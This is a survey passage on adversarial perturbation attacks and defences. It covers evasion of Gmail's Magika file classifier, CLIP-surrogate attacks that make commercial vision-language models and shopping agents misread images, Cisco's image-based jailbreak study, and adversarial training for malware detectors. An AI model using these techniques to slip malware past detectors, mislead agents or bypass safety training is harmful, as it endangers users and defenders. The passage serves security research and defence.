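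They also got one malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed, and had removed ".pdf" from its name because Gmail appeared to send files with that extension to the PDF scanner however Magika classified them. Ubuntu still opened the renamed file as a PDF, but other systems might not. The 90% rate therefore applies only to fooling Magika, and how often malware would get through Gmail is unknown.

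### Attacking a retrained copy

The Gmail demonstration was effectively a white-box attack, since the public model had the same weights as the one in production. To learn what would happen if Google kept its weights secret, Nasr and colleagues trained new copies of the model on similar data, computed the perturbations on one copy and tested them on another.

When the two copies had the same architecture and differed only in the randomness of training, attacks that changed ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time. The paper compares this with 90% for the white-box attack, which changed only five bytes, so the gap at ten bytes is probably somewhat wider. When the architectures differed, the success rate was notably lower.

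An attacker can recover much of this loss by training several surrogates and choosing changes that raise their average error. A change that works on only one surrogate adds little to the average, so this method tends to select changes that work on most of them, and those are more likely to work on the target too. As Nasr and colleagues added surrogates, the success rate approached that of the white-box attack.

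They also tested transfer when the surrogate and target receive different inputs from the same file, which most byte-image experiments leave out. Taking the target's bytes from secret positions, shifted by up to a few hundred bytes, greatly reduced transfer from a single surrogate. But an attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates, each with its own random positions, could still succeed more than 90% of the time. Using the target's answers on test files to narrow down the positions reduced the work. Similarly, a test with one surrogate might overstate how well a secret image width or resizing method protects a byte-image detector.

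### Scrambling the input with a secret key

Adversarial training was a poor solution for Magika. Training on files with up to ten changed bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training with 15 lowered it below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded almost every time.

Nasr and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the public model to reduce the cosine similarity between its gradients and the private model's, because transfer depends on that similarity. This helped against a single surrogate, but an attacker could overcome it by training many surrogates in the same way.

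The defence that worked is based on AES, a standard encryption method. It splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES with a secret key to each block before the classifier reads it. In standard AES, a round replaces each byte using a fixed table, moves and mixes the bytes, and combines them with the key, so changing one input byte usually changes four output bytes. An attacker without the key can't predict what the classifier will receive. The classifier can still learn from the scrambled bytes because the same block always produces the same result. One round had little effect on accuracy, but further rounds lowered it significantly.

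Nasr and colleagues then attacked the defended model using 512 surrogates, each with a different key. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of these successes may not be due to transfer, since changing many bytes at random also misled the model.

Google has deployed this defence in Gmail. It depends on keeping the key and weights secret, and an attacker who can test enough files on the system may still find changes that work. Nasr and colleagues are also unsure whether it would suit tasks that rely on subtler patterns than identifying file types does. Telling related malware families apart may be such a task.

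### Open encoders as surrogates for closed models

Few attackers could train their own copy of GPT-5, but they can download an image encoder that may process pictures in a similar way. They usually choose CLIP, a family of open models that convert pictures and captions into vectors and give matching pairs similar vectors. Yao, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, argue that CLIP and commercial models learned from similar collections of pictures and text and should therefore respond similarly to natural-looking images.

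In a typical attack of this kind, the attacker chooses a source picture and a target picture, then perturbs the source to maximise

cos(*F*(*x* + *δ*), *F*(*x*ₜ))

where *F* is the surrogate encoder, *x* the source and *x*ₜ the target. If *x* shows a dog and *x*ₜ an elephant, the aim is for a commercial model to describe the perturbed dog as an elephant. The calculation involves no language model and no question.

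A targeted attack is harder than just spoiling the description, because it has to move the picture's vector close to one particular vector, whereas many different vectors would spoil the description. If only half of the perturbation's effect carries over to the commercial model, a dog picture's vector may move too far for the model to identify a dog but not far enough for it to identify an elephant.

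Yao and colleagues asked commercial models to describe attacked photographs in 30 words. GPT-4o rated each answer's similarity to the description of the target picture from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.3 counted as a success. For a stricter "stealthy" rate, they excluded answers containing words such as "noise" or "overlay", which might alert a user.

PSI, the attack proposed in the paper, uses a diffusion model to redraw the source picture in small steps, each adding a little of the target's content. It has no fixed limit on the total change to a pixel, whereas FOA and AttackVLM, two earlier attacks in the table, had a budget of 16/255.

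| Model | AttackVLM | FOA | PSI | PSI, stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.0% | 75.8% | 78.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7% | 73.5% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Grok-4 | 2.6% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4% | 14.6% | 21.8% | 15.2% |

AttackVLM compares the two whole images, while FOA and PSI compare many regions. A perturbation that has to work on many regions is less likely to depend on a quirk of the surrogate. PSI's success rate on GPT-5 fell to 22.8% when Yao and colleagues replaced its changing comparisons with a single fixed one.

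The 0.3 threshold is generous. The judge's instructions describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related theme but not highly similar", so some successes may share only a general topic with the target.

### Newer models and smaller budgets

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested more recent models. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, also compares regions of the pictures. They found that shifting a region slightly could completely change a vision transformer's gradient, so the attack averages the gradients from ten regions at each step. It uses four CLIP encoders as surrogates. The table shows its success rates on 100 pairs of pictures:

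| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

These figures are less precise than they look. In the paper's main comparison, also at 16/255, GPT-6 Luna's rate was 76% instead of 58%. A larger test with 1,000 pairs gave rates of 52% to 61% for the three GPT-6 models, 88% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97% for Grok 4.7. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was only in the main comparison, where its rate was 97%.

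At 16/255, the perturbations were often hard to see. When people labeled each picture as perturbed or clean, they identified 42% of the perturbed ones and mislabeled 2% of the clean ones.

Newer models were not consistently harder to fool. The original M-Attack succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-5 but 40% on GPT-6 Astra. Claude models seem to show the opposite trend. Yao and colleagues measured a 12.4% success rate for M-Attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Zhao and colleagues measured 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Comparing these two rates is risky because they come from different papers. For the same attack on GPT-5, Yao and colleagues report 73.8% instead of 98%.

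An attack's success can depend as much on the surrogate as on the target. M-Attack-V2 fooled Claude 3.7 only 6% of the time when its surrogates were two encoders that divide images into patches 14 pixels wide, but 70% of the time with two that use 32-pixel patches. A low success rate may therefore result from an unsuitable surrogate, and is weak evidence by itself that the model is robust.

The scoring method makes a similar difference to the reported success rate. Zhao and colleagues also checked the answers for keywords that people had assigned to each target picture. On GPT-6 Astra, the judge counted 60% of attacks as successful, but only 20% of the answers matched all the keywords.

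Other recent work shows targeted transfer to commercial models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in one example all three described a perturbed picture of a panda as a dog.

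### LLaVA and Qwen in a mock shop

Most of these tests used photographs on their own. Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, placed perturbed product pictures in a mock online shop, where AI agents worked from screenshots of the pages. The agents used two open models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and had to buy the kind of product that the user requested. The table gives the share of correct purchases in 630 trials for each combination, with a budget of 16/255:

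| Attack | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Basic iterative method, white-box | 47.4% | 93.5% |
| PGD, white-box | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| Computed on four CLIP encoders | 33.1% | 84.5% |

The basic iterative method resembles PGD but always starts from the unaltered image. Paredes La Torre defines success as making the agent buy the attacker's product, but calculates the success rate as 100% minus the share of correct purchases. The resulting 66.9% for the CLIP attack on LLaVA therefore includes mistakes that the agent also made without an attack. The attack lowered the share of correct purchases by 57 percentage points for LLaVA and 14 for Qwen.

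Only the CLIP attack tests transfer, and it is doubtful whether its result on LLaVA counts. LLaVA-v1.5 uses one of the four CLIP encoders, so the attacker already knew the part of the model that processes images. Qwen2.5-VL uses a different encoder, which may explain much of its apparent robustness.

This would not explain why Qwen also withstood the two white-box attacks. On both models, those attacks did less damage than the CLIP attack, although full knowledge of the target should be an advantage. They may have been poorly optimised, or their perturbations may have worked less well once the picture was part of a larger screenshot. Qwen2.5-VL is not immune to attack, since VisInject used the weights of a smaller version to substantially change most of that version's answers.

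*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also found Qwen2.5-VL harder to fool, using a different surrogate and a task in which models judged whether pictures matched their captions. Three existing attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on a LLaVA model and between 50% and 67% of the time on two Qwen2.5-VL models. These attacks altered the captions as well as the pictures, so they test image perturbations less directly.

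### Making unreadable text readable to a model

Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels* (May 2026) examined images of written instructions that a safety-trained model should refuse. The researchers blurred, rotated or shrank the text to make it hard to read, then perturbed the image to bring its embedding closer to the embedding of the original text. They used four open embedding models as surrogates and allowed changes of up to 12.5%, or about 32 grey levels if this is a per-pixel limit.

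Cisco selected 50 instructions that had worked as plain text on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had failed on both as degraded pictures. After perturbation, the success rate rose to as much as 16% (8 of 50) on GPT-4o, for rotated text, and 28% (14 of 50) on Claude, for blurred text. The starting rate was zero because Cisco chose only instructions that had failed as pictures, so random variation between runs could only increase it. Repeating the test with the unperturbed pictures would have shown how much of the increase came from the perturbations.

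With very small text, GPT-4o failed to read 35 of the 50 pictures and refused 10 before perturbation. Afterward, it failed to read only 10 but refused 28, and the attack succeeded once. The perturbation made the text more readable to the model, but the model's safety training still blocked most of the instructions. This suggests that an attacker might be able to hide text in an infection screenshot that a model can read but an analyst can't. Cisco's attack starts with text that is already in the picture, which is easier than making a model read words that aren't there.

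### Why image jailbreaks transfer so poorly

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reported a much more reassuring result. It searched for universal image jailbreaks, single images that make a model comply with many different harmful requests, and found none that transferred broadly across more than 40 vision-language models. Jailbreaks transferred partially between models that had the same starting weights and differed only in some later training.

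The attacks on GPT-5 and its successors made a picture seem to show something else. This is easier than jailbreaking a model, because models need to recognise objects such as dogs and elephants in roughly the same way to be useful. A jailbreak has to change how the language model responds to a request, so it depends more on how information passes from the picture to the language model. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks* concludes that this connection is critical for transfer. That fits Gupta and colleagues' explanation that image jailbreaks act much like changes to a model's internal representation.

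A universal jailbreak also has to work with many requests, while PSI and M-Attack-V2 compute a new perturbation for each pair of pictures and only need the model to give a similar description. Cisco's jailbreaks had some success, but each perturbation only had to make one instruction easier for the model to read.

### From photographs to security screenshots

None of these transfer tests used phishing pages or infection screenshots. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) comes closest to a security use by testing image moderation, but cautions that its success rates may not apply to other models and applications. Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on chest X-rays and aerial photographs, where it fooled GPT-4o 97% and 93% of the time. The attack therefore works on more than everyday photographs, but these images contain little of the small text that fills a computer screen.

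The GPT-4o results are the most relevant to the Aurora study, which used the smaller gpt-4o-mini. M-Attack-V2 fooled GPT-4o 99% of the time on ordinary photographs, so an attacker could plausibly disrupt gpt-4o-mini's descriptions without access to its weights.

Criminals who collect the logs could alter the screenshots before passing them on, so the malware would not have to compute perturbations on victims' computers. A lighter version of M-Attack-V2 took about 24 seconds per image on one graphics card, so perturbing 50,000 screenshots would take about two weeks. The attack would work better for changing the type of screen a model describes than for inserting a false web address into the description. Yao and colleagues found that even PSI mainly conveys the target's subject and loses finer details.

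## Training detectors on attacked images

Gmail's secret key keeps attackers from knowing what the classifier will read. Adversarial training instead makes the classifier harder to fool by training it on attacked inputs with their correct labels. It is the most widely tested defence against adversarial perturbations, and its results depend heavily on which attacks the training includes.

### A minimum over a maximum

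Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training files. Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training in its standard form by asking for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each file:

minimum over *θ* of E[ maximum over *δ* in *S* of *J*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

As before, *θ* stands for the weights, *y* for the correct label and *J* for the loss. E is the average over the training files, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel.

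A malware detector could have either of two sets of weights. With the first, a malicious file has a loss of 0.1, but the worst perturbation in *S* raises it to 2.3. With the second, the loss is 0.3 and rises only to 0.6. Ordinary training favors the first set, and adversarial training favors the second. Under attack, the probability that the first detector assigns to the file being malicious falls from 90% to 10%, while the second detector's falls from 74% to 55%. The second detector is less confident about the unaltered file but still classifies it correctly after the attack.

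Nobody can check every perturbation in *S*, so the training program uses PGD to estimate the maximum. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current weights, calculates the loss on the attacked images with their original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so an update with five PGD steps takes roughly six times as much.

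A weak attack is a poor substitute for PGD in this loop. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM and a large budget, the network learned to handle FGSM's narrow range of perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. PGD training was too hard for small networks, however, and they ended up giving every image the same label.

The attacks also have to keep up with the network. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 photographs with a budget of 8/255. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network trained without attacks. Its accuracy under PGD depended on where the perturbations came from:

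| Network used to compute the perturbations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| Another copy with adversarial training | 64.2% |
| The tested network itself, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| The tested network itself, 20 steps | 45.8% |

An attacker with full knowledge of the network could fool it on more than half of all photographs. But PGD would appear to hardly affect the network if it were tested only on images made against its undefended predecessor.

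### COPYCAT's one round of retraining

Khormali and colleagues used a simpler procedure in *COPYCAT*. They attacked their original network with all five of their pixel-space methods, added the attacked images to the training set, and trained a new network once on the enlarged set. The table shows how often each attack succeeded before and after:

| Attack | Windows, before | Windows, after | Connected devices, before | Connected devices, after |
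|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.08% | 8.68% | 93.19% | 0.80% |
| PGD | 99.63% | 27.80% | 100% | 5.47% |
| Momentum iterative method | 99.54% | 77.76% | 100% | 4.98% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.45% | 26.12% | 100% | 15.76% |
| DeepFool | 99.45% | 83.24% | 100% | 97.43% |

Khormali and colleagues do not state whether they recomputed the attacks on the new network before testing it, and their results give conflicting evidence. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, so a recomputed version should usually have been able to enlarge them until it fooled the new network. Its success rate of 26% therefore suggests that they reused the old images. But DeepFool's success rate of 83% looks more like the result of a recomputed attack. Its changes were the smallest of the five attacks on Windows malware, only just large enough to fool the old network, so the old images would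 probably have fooled a new network trained on similar images less often.

If they reused the old images, the fall from 99.08% to 8.68% shows only that the new network could handle FGSM images made for its predecessor. If they recomputed the attacks, which is the more favourable reading, DeepFool still worked most of the time. Because an attacker can choose whichever method works best, the defended network was even then open to attack on at least 83% of the Windows files and 97% of the files for connected devices.

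They also tested the new network only on edited images that could not run as programs, not on the padded and injected files in which the malware still worked. They concede that the defence does not adapt to unknown attacks.

*Mal-D2GAN* (2025) shows that a fresh attack can defeat a retrained detector, although its detectors do not use images. A random forest retrained on attacked malware caught 100% of it. The attacker then retrained the network that generates the attacks against the new forest, which caught only 0.29% of the new malware. The same forest design caught 17% of the new malware from one older generator and all of it from another, so retraining did not help every attacker.

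Nasr and colleagues' test of adversarial training on Magika had a similar mismatch. They computed the training examples on the public model instead of the private one they were training, which may partly explain why attacks still transferred when the attacker could change more bytes.

### Q-MALDetect

El Maouaki and colleagues attacked the current version of their network throughout training. Their October 2026 detector, Q-MALDetect, combines a convolutional network with a small quantum circuit, which they simulated on an ordinary computer. The convolutional part reduces a byte image to 1,024 numbers, and another layer reduces these to the 2⁴ = 16 needed to describe the joint state of the circuit's four qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. A final layer turns four measurements of the circuit into a probability that the file is malicious.

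The dataset contains 600 harmless and 700 malicious Linux programs. El Maouaki and colleagues trained the detector on all the harmless programs and 600 of the malicious ones, and kept the other 100 for testing attacks. Each image shows the first 50,176 bytes of a file.

Adversarial training consisted of five more passes over the training data, starting from the finished detector. In each pass, new PGD images replaced half of the corresponding originals. Training also included a fixed set of rebuilt programs whose added do-nothing instructions had fooled the original detector.

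The instruction attack uses a heat map to find an influential place in the program's code and inserts up to 200 do-nothing instructions there, each 6 to 11 bytes long. One version picks the instructions at random, and the other learns which to pick by trial and error. The table gives average success rates over three training runs:

| Attack | No defence | Autoencoder filter | Adversarial training |
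|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.3% | 25.3% | 5.0% |
| PGD | 52.3% | 27.3% | 5.7% |
| FGSM followed by PGD | 78.7% | 50.7% | 34.0% |
| Inserted instructions, random | 32.9% | 39.7% | 9.0% |
| Inserted instructions, learned | 29.8% | 37.2% | 7.7% |

Adversarial training greatly reduced the success of both pixel-space and executable-aware attacks, but the training data included examples of both. The combined attack was harder to stop. Its PGD stage starts from the FGSM image with a new perturbation budget, so a pixel can change by up to 0.02 in total, twice as much as in the training images.

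The learned insertions did no better than random ones, and further tests showed no consistent advantage for longer or shorter instructions. This is probably because any insertion displaces the rest of the file in the image, whatever the inserted bytes are. The rebuilt programs in the training set had exposed the detector to this kind of displacement.

### A filter that helped with the wrong attack

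An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. El Maouaki and colleagues trained one on unaltered byte images, placed it in front of the detector, and trained the detector on the reconstructed images. The autoencoder compresses 50,176 pixels into 128 numbers, so it loses much of the fine detail, including part of a faint perturbation.

This roughly halved PGD's success rate, even though the attacker could calculate gradients through the autoencoder. But the success rate rose from 32.9% to 39.7% for random insertions and from 29.8% to 37.2% for learned ones. Moving part of a file changes its broad layout, which a compressed picture probably preserves better than fine detail.

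El Maouaki and colleagues offer another explanation, based on 495 pairs of heat maps. With the autoencoder, the program's code accounted for 45.7% of the weight in the highlighted area, up from 35.2%, so the detector may have come to depend more on the region where the attack inserts instructions. They note that this does not prove cause and effect, and the shift occurred in only 60% of the files.

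The increases are also small for a test with 100 malicious files, especially since the executable-aware rates count only files that the attack successfully rebuilt. The results are better evidence that the autoencoder failed to stop inserted instructions than that it made them more effective.

### Counting false alarms

El Maouaki and colleagues do not report Q-MALDetect's false alarm rate after adversarial training, though they acknowledge that it matters for deployment. Without it, we cannot tell whether the training made the detector better at distinguishing malicious files from benign ones. Some of the improvement could come from the detector becoming more likely to label any file malicious, since a detector that labelled every file malicious would score 0% in every row of the table.

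Their figures for the original detector don't supply the missing information. It had an accuracy of 97.2% and wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless programs, or about 31 of the 600, but they measured both on its training files. No harmless programs were left for a separate test. Even if the rate held for new files, a company that scanned 10,000 harmless programs would get about 520 false alarms.

The experiment also provides little evidence on whether quantum circuits help. Changing the number of qubits from two to nine had no consistent effect on the attacks, and the experiment included no conventional detector of matching design for comparison.

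### Training against PGD and MalGuise

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (April 2026), Li, Akil and Bertino set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.5%, 1% or 2% of a set of harmless programs, then measured how much malware it caught. Because this fixes the false alarm rate, a detector will miss more malware if adversarial training makes it worse at distinguishing malware from harmless programs.

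AdvDA is a detector designed to cope with changes in malware over time. It converts Windows programs to images and passes them to a ResNet18 pretrained on photographs. The "adversarial" in its name refers to how it is trained, not to perturbed inputs. One part of the system tries to tell older files from recent ones, while the rest learns to represent them so that the first part can't. This is meant to keep what the detector learned from older malware applicable to recent files.

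The older malware dated from March to May 2024. Each month from July to November, the researchers retrained the detector with 500 recent files and tested it on the following month's malware.

They attacked it with PGD, using full knowledge of the model, and with MalGuise, which edits the program and has access only to the detector's score. MalGuise replaces one of the program's function calls with a jump to a new section of the file, which contains some do-nothing instructions, the original call and a jump back. It then converts the edited program to an image, checks the score and tries other calls. After 40 attempts it keeps the best edit and starts looking for another. It can make up to six edits, and the file may grow by at most 5%.

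The table shows averages over the five months and three false alarm rates. For detectors trained on PGD images, the PGD column uses the same perturbation budget as in training. Against the other detectors, PGD succeeded every time at both 2/255 and 8/255.

| Attacked files in training | PGD success | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
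| PGD at 2/255, recent files | 28.6% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 hours |
| PGD at 2/255, older and recent files | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| PGD at 8/255, older and recent files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| MalGuise, recent files | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| MalGuise, older and recent files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

Li and colleagues calculated the success rates only on malware that all nine of their detectors had caught before the attack, which came to between 54 and 541 files depending on the month and threshold. This makes the detectors comparable, but it leaves out malware that some of them only narrowly recognised or missed, which may be easier to disguise.

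Training on PGD images worked well against perturbations within the training budget. When the attacker used 8/255 against the detector trained at 2/255, the attack's success rate rose from 3.2% to 75.9%. Mądry and colleagues had found a similarly sharp drop in accuracy on handwritten digits just beyond the training budget. Training at 8/255 lowered the 8/255 attack's success rate to 12.1%, but the detector missed almost 13 more of every 100 unaltered malware files than the original detector had.

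Training on attacked versions of only the recent files worked best against MalGuise. It cut the attack's success rate from 12.9% to 5.1% and barely changed the detection of unaltered malware. Li and colleagues made these training files once, against the undefended detector, and then ran MalGuise again on the trained detector, so a fixed set of old attacks can give some protection.

Replacing the older malware with edited versions reduced MalGuise's success by another two percentage points, but the detector then missed 39 more of every 100 unaltered malware files than the original detector did. Li and colleagues attribute this to edits that are too specific to each program for the detector to learn much about others. The training setup probably contributed too, because it no longer included the older programs in their unaltered form. Producing the edited older files also took 17.66 of the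 18.40 hours.

### Why the protection did not carry over

Training on MalGuise files gave no protection against PGD. Training on PGD images left MalGuise's success rate between 10% and 15%, which was about the same as without a defence, given how much the rates varied from month to month.

PGD can alter every pixel, but by no more than 2 or 8 grey levels. MalGuise leaves most of the original bytes unchanged but can replace a few with completely different values. A change from 0 to 255 is about 32 times the larger PGD limit. In the formula, each attack has its own set *S*, and a low loss on one set does not guarantee a low loss on the other. A network trained to be robust to faint changes across the whole picture can still be sensitive to a large change in one place.

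This difference may also explain why MalGuise did poorly against the undefended detector. Li and colleagues suggest that the ResNet18 relies on broad patterns in the image and is not very sensitive to scattered local changes. They checked their copy of MalGuise on MalConv, where it succeeded more than 90% of the time. MalGuise also had less information than PGD, which partly explains the gap between 12.9% and 100%.

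A ResNet18 is not generally hard to evade with edited programs, though. In *EXE-Bench* (2026), the two weakest attacks defeated an image classifier of this type. One changes the legacy DOS header at the start of a Windows file, and the other shifts the file's contents. MalGuise displaces much less because it puts its new code in an added section and leaves the original instructions in place.

Training on one attack can protect against another when the attacks have more in common. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained MalConv on working malware that they edited in three ways. One method moved blocks of code and filled the gaps with do-nothing instructions, another replaced instructions with equivalents, and the third added bytes to the end of the file. In the best cases, training on a method cut its success rate from 90% to 5%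 for moving code, from 26% to 6% for replacing instructions and from 84% to 30% for adding bytes.

Training on the moved code also made the other two attacks less successful. Lucas and colleagues think this is because moving code and appending bytes both add blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the detector. A version trained on all three methods caught 49% of malware altered with edits that were not in its training, such as renamed or added sections, compared with 23% for the original.

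Even training on changes that broke the programs gave them some protection. When they let the training attack set the most influential 1% of bytes to any value, all three working attacks succeeded less often, but the share of unaltered malware caught at a false alarm rate of 0.1% fell from 96% to 86%. Training on the working attacks usually lowered this share less, to between 90% and 95%. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found that unrealistic examples can protect against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions. Li and colleagues' results suggest that faint changes to every pixel do not meet those conditions for MalGuise.

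### The price of realistic examples

Computing PGD images added less than an hour to each round of AdvDA's training. Realistic examples take longer because the attack has to edit and rebuild programs. Lucas and colleagues needed more than 140 parallel workers on 13 servers to cut one pass through their training data to between one and ten days. Making examples with random code-moving edits, without searching for effective ones, took nearly as long, and training on those examples lowered the code-moving attack's success only from 90% to 78%.

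Researchers have looked for faster training methods. *RoMA* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector that reads raw bytes and attributes malware to known hacking groups. It attacks the training examples with a single FGSM step, starting from perturbation patterns learned during training to make the attack stronger. The detector's accuracy under PGD attacks stayed above 80%, and training was more than twice as fast as with the next-best method.

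Training a detector on a stronger attack can justify the extra effort. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on Android malware detectors that use lists of app features instead of images. Both attacks copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malware, but the stronger one had learned from experience which pieces to choose. Training on the stronger attack brought the success rate of both below 17%, while training on the weaker one left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the stronger attack. Training on the stronger attack was less effective when the attacker had access to pieces of code that the defender had not used in training.

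## Filtering, smoothing and combining evidence

Adversarial training changes a detector's weights. A defender can instead change the input before it reaches the classifier, as Q-MALDetect's autoencoder and Gmail's secret key do, or combine several predictions into one decision. Some of these defences need little computation, and some have a mathematical guarantee. Their test results are weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker in the test knew about the defence and could adapt to it.

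### Cutting off appended bytes

The header of a Windows program lists its sections and their positions in the file, so a defender can find where the last section ends and the overlay begins. If the converter drops the overlay before making the image, the image won't contain the 4.4 MB program that Khormali and colleagues appended in COPYCAT. An attacker who knows the overlay is dropped gains nothing by appending different bytes.

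But the attacker can put the bytes elsewhere, which is why Benkraouda and colleagues scattered do-nothing instructions through the code. *EXE-Bench*, a July 2026 benchmark of 30 malware detectors, includes two other attacks that survive the trimming. Content-shift opens a gap between the headers and the first section and fills it with new bytes. GAMMA copies data from harmless programs into the malware as new sections, which the header lists like any others.

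Cutting can also remove useful evidence, since some installers and malware keep important data in the overlay. After UPX packing, the network Brosolo and colleagues tested seemed to rely on the overlay.

### Coarser pixel values

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of fewer possible values, so that small changes may vanish. To keep *b* of a pixel's eight bits, the converter calculates

*Q*(*x*) = 2⁸⁻ᵇ · round(*x* / 2⁸⁻ᵇ)

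Rounding to four bits turns every pixel value into a multiple of 16. Values from 73 to 87 all become 80, so changing a pixel of 77 by two grey levels has no effect. But 89 becomes 96, so raising a pixel from 87 to 89 changes its rounded value by 16.

These effects can cancel out. If all pixel values were equally common, a two-level change in the attacker's preferred direction would push one pixel in eight across a rounding boundary. Each of those pixels would move 16 levels, so the average change would be two levels per pixel, the same as without rounding. Rounding should help more with byte images because they contain many zeros, which would have to rise by more than eight levels to cross a boundary. An attacker who knows the rounding interval can still target pixels near a boundary.

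*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, November 2025) tested a version of this defence on file measurements instead of pixels. The network takes in 2,381 numbers about each Windows program, such as byte frequencies and header fields, and the attacker changed those numbers directly. The defence keeps eight bits when the network is confident and six or four when it is not. A second classifier checks the uncertain files.

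| Defence | Average attack success | Accuracy on unaltered files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 91.4% |
| Feature squeezing, an earlier way of limiting precision | 58.2% | 90.9% |
| Confidence-based rounding | 44.5% | 90.8% |
| Second classifier | 42.1% | 91.2% |
| Confidence-based rounding and second classifier | 34.4% | 91.0% |
| Adversarial training | 28.6% | 90.8% |

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi allowed the attacker to adapt. One attack calculated gradients as if there were no rounding and averaged them over the network's random variation. It succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. They take the similar results across attacks as a sign of genuine robustness. But an attack designed for a defence should do at least as well as one that ignores it, and this one used at most 50 queries, so it may have stopped too early.

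They also describe their system as 5.7 times more efficient than adversarial training. They assume for this comparison that adversarial training makes every scan ten times slower. But it adds work only during training, and the trained network scans files as fast as an ordinary network of the same size.

### Judging a large image in parts

Attacks that enlarge a file work partly because resizing shrinks the original content into a small part of the picture. In 2023, *High-resolution Image-based Malware Classification using Multiple Instance Learning* proposed avoiding resizing by cutting each file's image into patches of 224×224 pixels. Multiple-instance learning trains a model on collections of items, here the patches from each file, when only the whole collection has a label. A convolutional network summarises each patch as 512 numbers, and a smaller network scores the patch's importance.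 The classifier then predicts the malware family from a weighted average of the 12 highest-scoring patches.

The test used BIG 2015 files enlarged to 100 million bytes. A typical file grew from about 13 patches to about 2,000.

| Classifier | Unaltered files | Zeros appended | Random bytes appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, resized | 96.3% | 22.8% | 4.3% |
| Patches | 97.3% | 94.0% | 84.5% |
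| Patches, with a more complex scoring network | 95.0% | 96.6% | 82.7% |

The resizing classifier labelled every file with added zeros as Lollipop, so its 22.8% accuracy is that family's share of the test set. Without the limit of 12, the patch classifier's accuracy under attack was 3% to 5%, because the many patches of noise, each with a tiny score, could together receive over 80% of the weight.

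The attacker in this test knew the classifier's general design but did not adapt the added bytes to it. An attacker who also had the classifier's weights could search for patches that score higher than the malware's own. Twelve such patches would fill every place in the average and add only about 600 kB to the file. The researchers did not test this attack, but they expected their classifier to struggle if someone added parts of harmless programs or of other malware families.

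### Randomized smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the detector's answer. Randomized smoothing is a common way to obtain such a proof. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel, then classifies each copy and takes the majority answer.

If two pictures differ only slightly, their noisy copies overlap so much that the votes must be similar. Suppose a share *p* of the copies come out as malicious, and an attacker adds a perturbation of length ‖*δ*‖, the square root of the sum of squared changes. In the worst case, the share falls to

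Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The majority cannot change while this share stays above one half, so the answer is safe for any perturbation shorter than the certified radius

*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

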